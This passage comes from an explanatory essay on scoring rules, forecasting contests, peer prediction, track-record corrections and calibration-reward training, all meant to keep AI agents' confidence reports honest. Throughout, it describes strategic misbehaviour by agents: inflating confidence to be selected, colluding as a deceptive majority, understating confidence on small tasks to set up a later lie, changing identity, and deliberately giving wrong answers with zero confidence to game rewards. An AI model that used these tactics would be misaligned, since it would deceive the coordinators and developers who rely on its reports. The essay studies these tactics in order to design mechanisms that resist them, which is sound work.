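
Compensated scoring seems the better choice when agents can calculate their payoffs accurately, and pivot scoring when they can't. In the database task, where a program with accurate payoffs chose every report, both rules led to the same selections as honest reporting. The two chosen diagnoses met the benchmark's standard in 90.7% of cases under pivot scoring and 62.7% under plain scoring.

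### The designer must know every benefit

These rules work only if the coordinator deducts the right amount. Suppose a place is worth 1 to an agent and the coordinator deducts 0.95. The agent still gains 0.05 from being selected, so the original problem returns. Under compensated scoring, an agent gains from any lie of up to about 0.22 that wins it a place, since 0.22² is just under 0.05. Under pivot scoring, it gains only if it is within about 0.05 of the rival it has to overtake, because it also pays for displacing that rival.

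If the coordinator deducts too much, agents have a reason to understate their confidence instead of overstating it. For example, an agent that loses 0.05 by being selected has a reason to report low confidence so that a rival is selected.

Zhou and colleagues found that when the deduction was off by 5%, the share of cases in which agents' reports led to the same selection as honest reports would have fell from 100% to 46.5% under pivot scoring and to about 15% under compensated scoring. A real coordinator could easily be off by more than 5%, because it may not know everything an agent gains from being selected. Selection might bring the agent more work later, or its developer might keep the versions that are selected most often. Even if the coordinator knew about these benefits, it would have to express them in the same units as the score.

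The proof also assumes that agents are risk-neutral, care only about the current round and can't change their answers after seeing the rules. It doesn't cover agents that collude, or a coordinator that has to balance its payments and charges.

Payments also have to influence the agent's behavior. An ordinary language model has no money to lose, so a charge affects it only if it responds to points described in its prompt or if training turns those points into a reward. Lovén and Tarkoma make this objection to charging for approval, and their high cutoff avoids such charges. But the cutoff depends on the weight the agent gives approval relative to accuracy, which comes from its training and which the coordinator has to estimate.

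### Contests that keep forecasters honest

Sometimes a designer wants to award a single prize to the best forecaster. As described earlier, a prize for the best Brier score encourages forecasters to exaggerate, and this also happens in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

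Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without chance can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, but such a contest has only finitely many possible results, so some different reports must lead to the same result.

Their solution is a lottery. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the contest then adjusts that chance according to how the forecaster's score compares with the average of the others:

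chance of winning = 1/*n* + (own score − average score of the others)/*n*

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it has the best chance of winning when it maximizes its own expected score, which it does by reporting honestly.

Suppose one agent believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes 0.9. If the best score wins, the first agent can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 80%, by its own estimate, by reporting 0.91. In the lottery, the same lie lowers its chance from 50.5% to 49.9%. Risk aversion doesn't matter because there is only one prize, and every agent that wants it prefers a higher chance of winning.

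However, the lottery often fails to pick the best forecaster. With *n* forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among six wins at most a third of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, when two forecasters compete on one event, no contest that makes honest reporting the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often than the lottery does.

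With many events, the designer can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. If one agent honestly reports 0.6 on every event and its rival reports 0.8, the honest agent wins each lottery with a 52% chance. Its chance of winning the prize is about 66% after 100 events and 90% after 1,000. The incentive to report honestly also depends on agents treating the events as unrelated, which they might not do if the tasks draw on the same faulty database.

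A coordinator could use these contests to decide which agent gets the next batch of work, but not to choose an answer, because the contests can't be scored until the outcomes are known. If agents report confidence in their own answers, though, they can win by doing bad work. An agent with a 0.6 chance of being right expects a score of 0.76 if it reports that chance honestly, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence gets a perfect 1. The designer would have to reward right answers too, or have the agents forecast events they can't influence.

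### Scoring agents against each other

Scores and audits require somebody to find out which answers are right. For an open-ended report or a forecast about the distant future, that may be impossible or take too long. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report.

Suppose two agents check the same answer, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each check gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, independently of the other. An agent that finds the answer good should expect the other agent's check to agree 68% of the time. The coordinator turns a report of "good" into a 0.68 forecast that the other agent will also report "good", and a report of "bad" into a 0.32 forecast. It then grades the forecast by its Brier score, where lower is better. If the other agent is honest,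 an honest agent expects a score of 0.22 and a lying one expects 0.35, so honesty is an equilibrium.

But if both agents always report "good", each scores 0.10, which is better than the honest score, and neither gains by switching to "bad". *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that under the original method, uninformative equilibria like this one can score at least as well as honesty, and that the method works only if the agents' private evidence is related. Agents' reports about their own separate answers may not meet this condition, so a coordinator would need several agents to assess the same piece of work.

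Later methods remove the reward for always giving the same report. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a separate language model, called the expert, to predict one agent's answer with and without seeing a second agent's answer. The second agent's reward is the increase in the log probability that the expert gives to the first agent's actual answer after seeing the second's. If everyone gives the same answer every time, the expert can already predict it, so nobody gets a reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium with the highest possible expected reward if all agents and experts start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. If they don't, honesty is still nearly optimal when the group is large and varied enough.

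They also tested the method in training. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using any correct answers, then recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it helped train. These models wrote full answers with reasoning and did not report confidence.

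Rewards based on shared information also can't establish what a report means. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a score that an agent with honest peers can't improve by misreporting. But the proof makes an exception for relabeling, because an agent that consistently swaps "high" and "low" conveys just as much information and earns the same reward. The coordinator needs at least some answers with known outcomes to learn what the agents mean by each label.

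Collusion is a harder problem. Qiu and colleagues ran groups of four agents with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B as the expert. A single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive agents scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest answers generally scored better, although the results were mixed when three agents were deceptive. The theorems cover only agents that deceive on their own.

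Agents that compete for selection may form a deceptive majority without agreeing to, because the same incentive pushes all of them to report high confidence. Agents that run on the same model also share honest mistakes, and peer prediction can reward a mistake that other agents are likely to repeat. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

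### Correcting agents from their records

A coordinator that can't pay agents can still correct their reports using past results, as Armstrong's coordinator does. This works well for an agent that always misjudges itself in the same way, but an agent that expects the correction can adapt to it.

Suppose half of an agent's answers have a 0.7 chance of being right, the other half have a 0.5 chance, and the coordinator breaks even on answers with a 0.65 chance. If the agent reports 0.7 every time, its answers are right 60% of the time, and the coordinator stops using them. But the agent can report 0.7 for all of its good answers and a third of its weak ones. The answers it reports at 0.7 are then right 65% of the time, so the coordinator has no reason to reject them. The correction limits the bluffing, but the coordinator gains nothing from the agent's work, as in the partly honest equilibria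 of animal signaling.

An agent can also prepare for a large lie by understating its confidence on small tasks. If it reports 0.5 on answers that are right 75% of the time, a coordinator that multiplies all its reports by one correction factor will use a factor of 1.5. The agent can later report 0.6 on a weak answer and have the coordinator read it as 0.9. Using separate corrections for different kinds of task and different ranges of confidence makes this harder, but each correction is then based on fewer results.

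Small distortions take a long time to detect. Lovén and Tarkoma note that the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of *d* grows in proportion to 1/*d*², so halving the inflation roughly quadruples the number needed. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent can hide failures by getting itself rejected. Random audits that include rejected answers would at least reveal those failures.

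A correction also becomes less effective if an agent can change its identity. Suppose the coordinator has learned to read one agent's 0.9 as 0.6 but reads a newcomer's 0.9 as 0.75. The agent then gains by returning under a new name. If many agents do this, newcomers become less reliable on average, and the coordinator has to discount all their reports, including those from honest newcomers. The coordinator could instead attach records to the underlying model and its instructions, or require newcomers to answer test questions first. Neither method is secure, because an update can change how a model reports, and a strategic newcomer can report honestly until it passes the test.

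### Training models with calibration rewards

Developers can also build the score into a model's training. Standard training on problems with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain, since a wrong guess is not penalized. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed an alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence figure *q*, and the Brier score is subtracted from the usual reward of 1 or 0.

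If the answer's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with the model's accuracy, so the model has an incentive both to report honestly and to find better answers.

Training on the Brier score alone removes the second reason. A model can get a perfect score by always giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them. This seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained this way got almost no questions right, yet its calibration error was only 0.005.

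The same study shows a trade-off between rewards that do preserve accuracy. On one group of questions, a model trained on correctness minus the Brier score was right 63% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.64. A model trained on a variant called Brier-2 was right only 53% of the time, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77. On a harder group, the first model was right 42% of the time and the Brier-2 model 23%.

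*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. If a model has an even chance of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is 0.25 with the Brier score but −0.19 with the logarithmic one. With the logarithmic score, it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence and get a reward of about zero.

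A large enough weight on the Brier score causes the same problem. With a weight of *w*, an honest model's expected reward is *p* − *wp*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*w*. At a weight of 2, the model does better by failing on purpose if its chance of being right is below 0.5. At a weight of 100, which would barely deter the lie from 0.60 to 0.70 described earlier, that threshold rises to 0.99, before counting any benefit from selection. A developer who raises the weight to discourage inflated reports therefore also has to raise the reward for right answers.

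Researchers continue to refine these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, keeps the reward of correctness minus the Brier score but uses both the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning and its confidence in the final answer.

### Whether the training survives a selection reward

None of these studies trained a model to be calibrated and then rewarded it for being selected. The theory suggests that calibration would not last if training continued with both rewards. Adding a selection benefit *b* changes the expected reward to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², plus *b* if the model wins a place. As before, a model near the cutoff would gain by overstating its confidence.

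More accurate beliefs don't remove this incentive. Zhou and colleagues had agents improve their estimates by working together, which lowered the Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198. But when a program then chose the most profitable reports under plain scoring, those reports differed from the improved estimates by 0.221 on average, and the resulting selection matched the one the improved estimates would have produced in only 2.5% of queries. Under pivot scoring, the selections matched in every case.

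The answer is less clear if the developer stops training before the model enters a competition. A model that has learned to report its true confidence might keep doing so, especially if nobody mentions the reward. But in the experiments, language models changed their reports as soon as a prompt described a selection benefit. Calibration training might weaken that response, or the model might learn to be calibrated only on prompts like those used in training.

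To separate these possibilities, researchers could run the comparison from the last section, with and without a reward for selection, on a model before and after calibration training. They could then continue training with selection rewards of different sizes and see when the reports begin to change. They should keep the answers fixed, because a model that learns to choose easier answers or to fail on purpose could appear well calibrated while becoming less useful.
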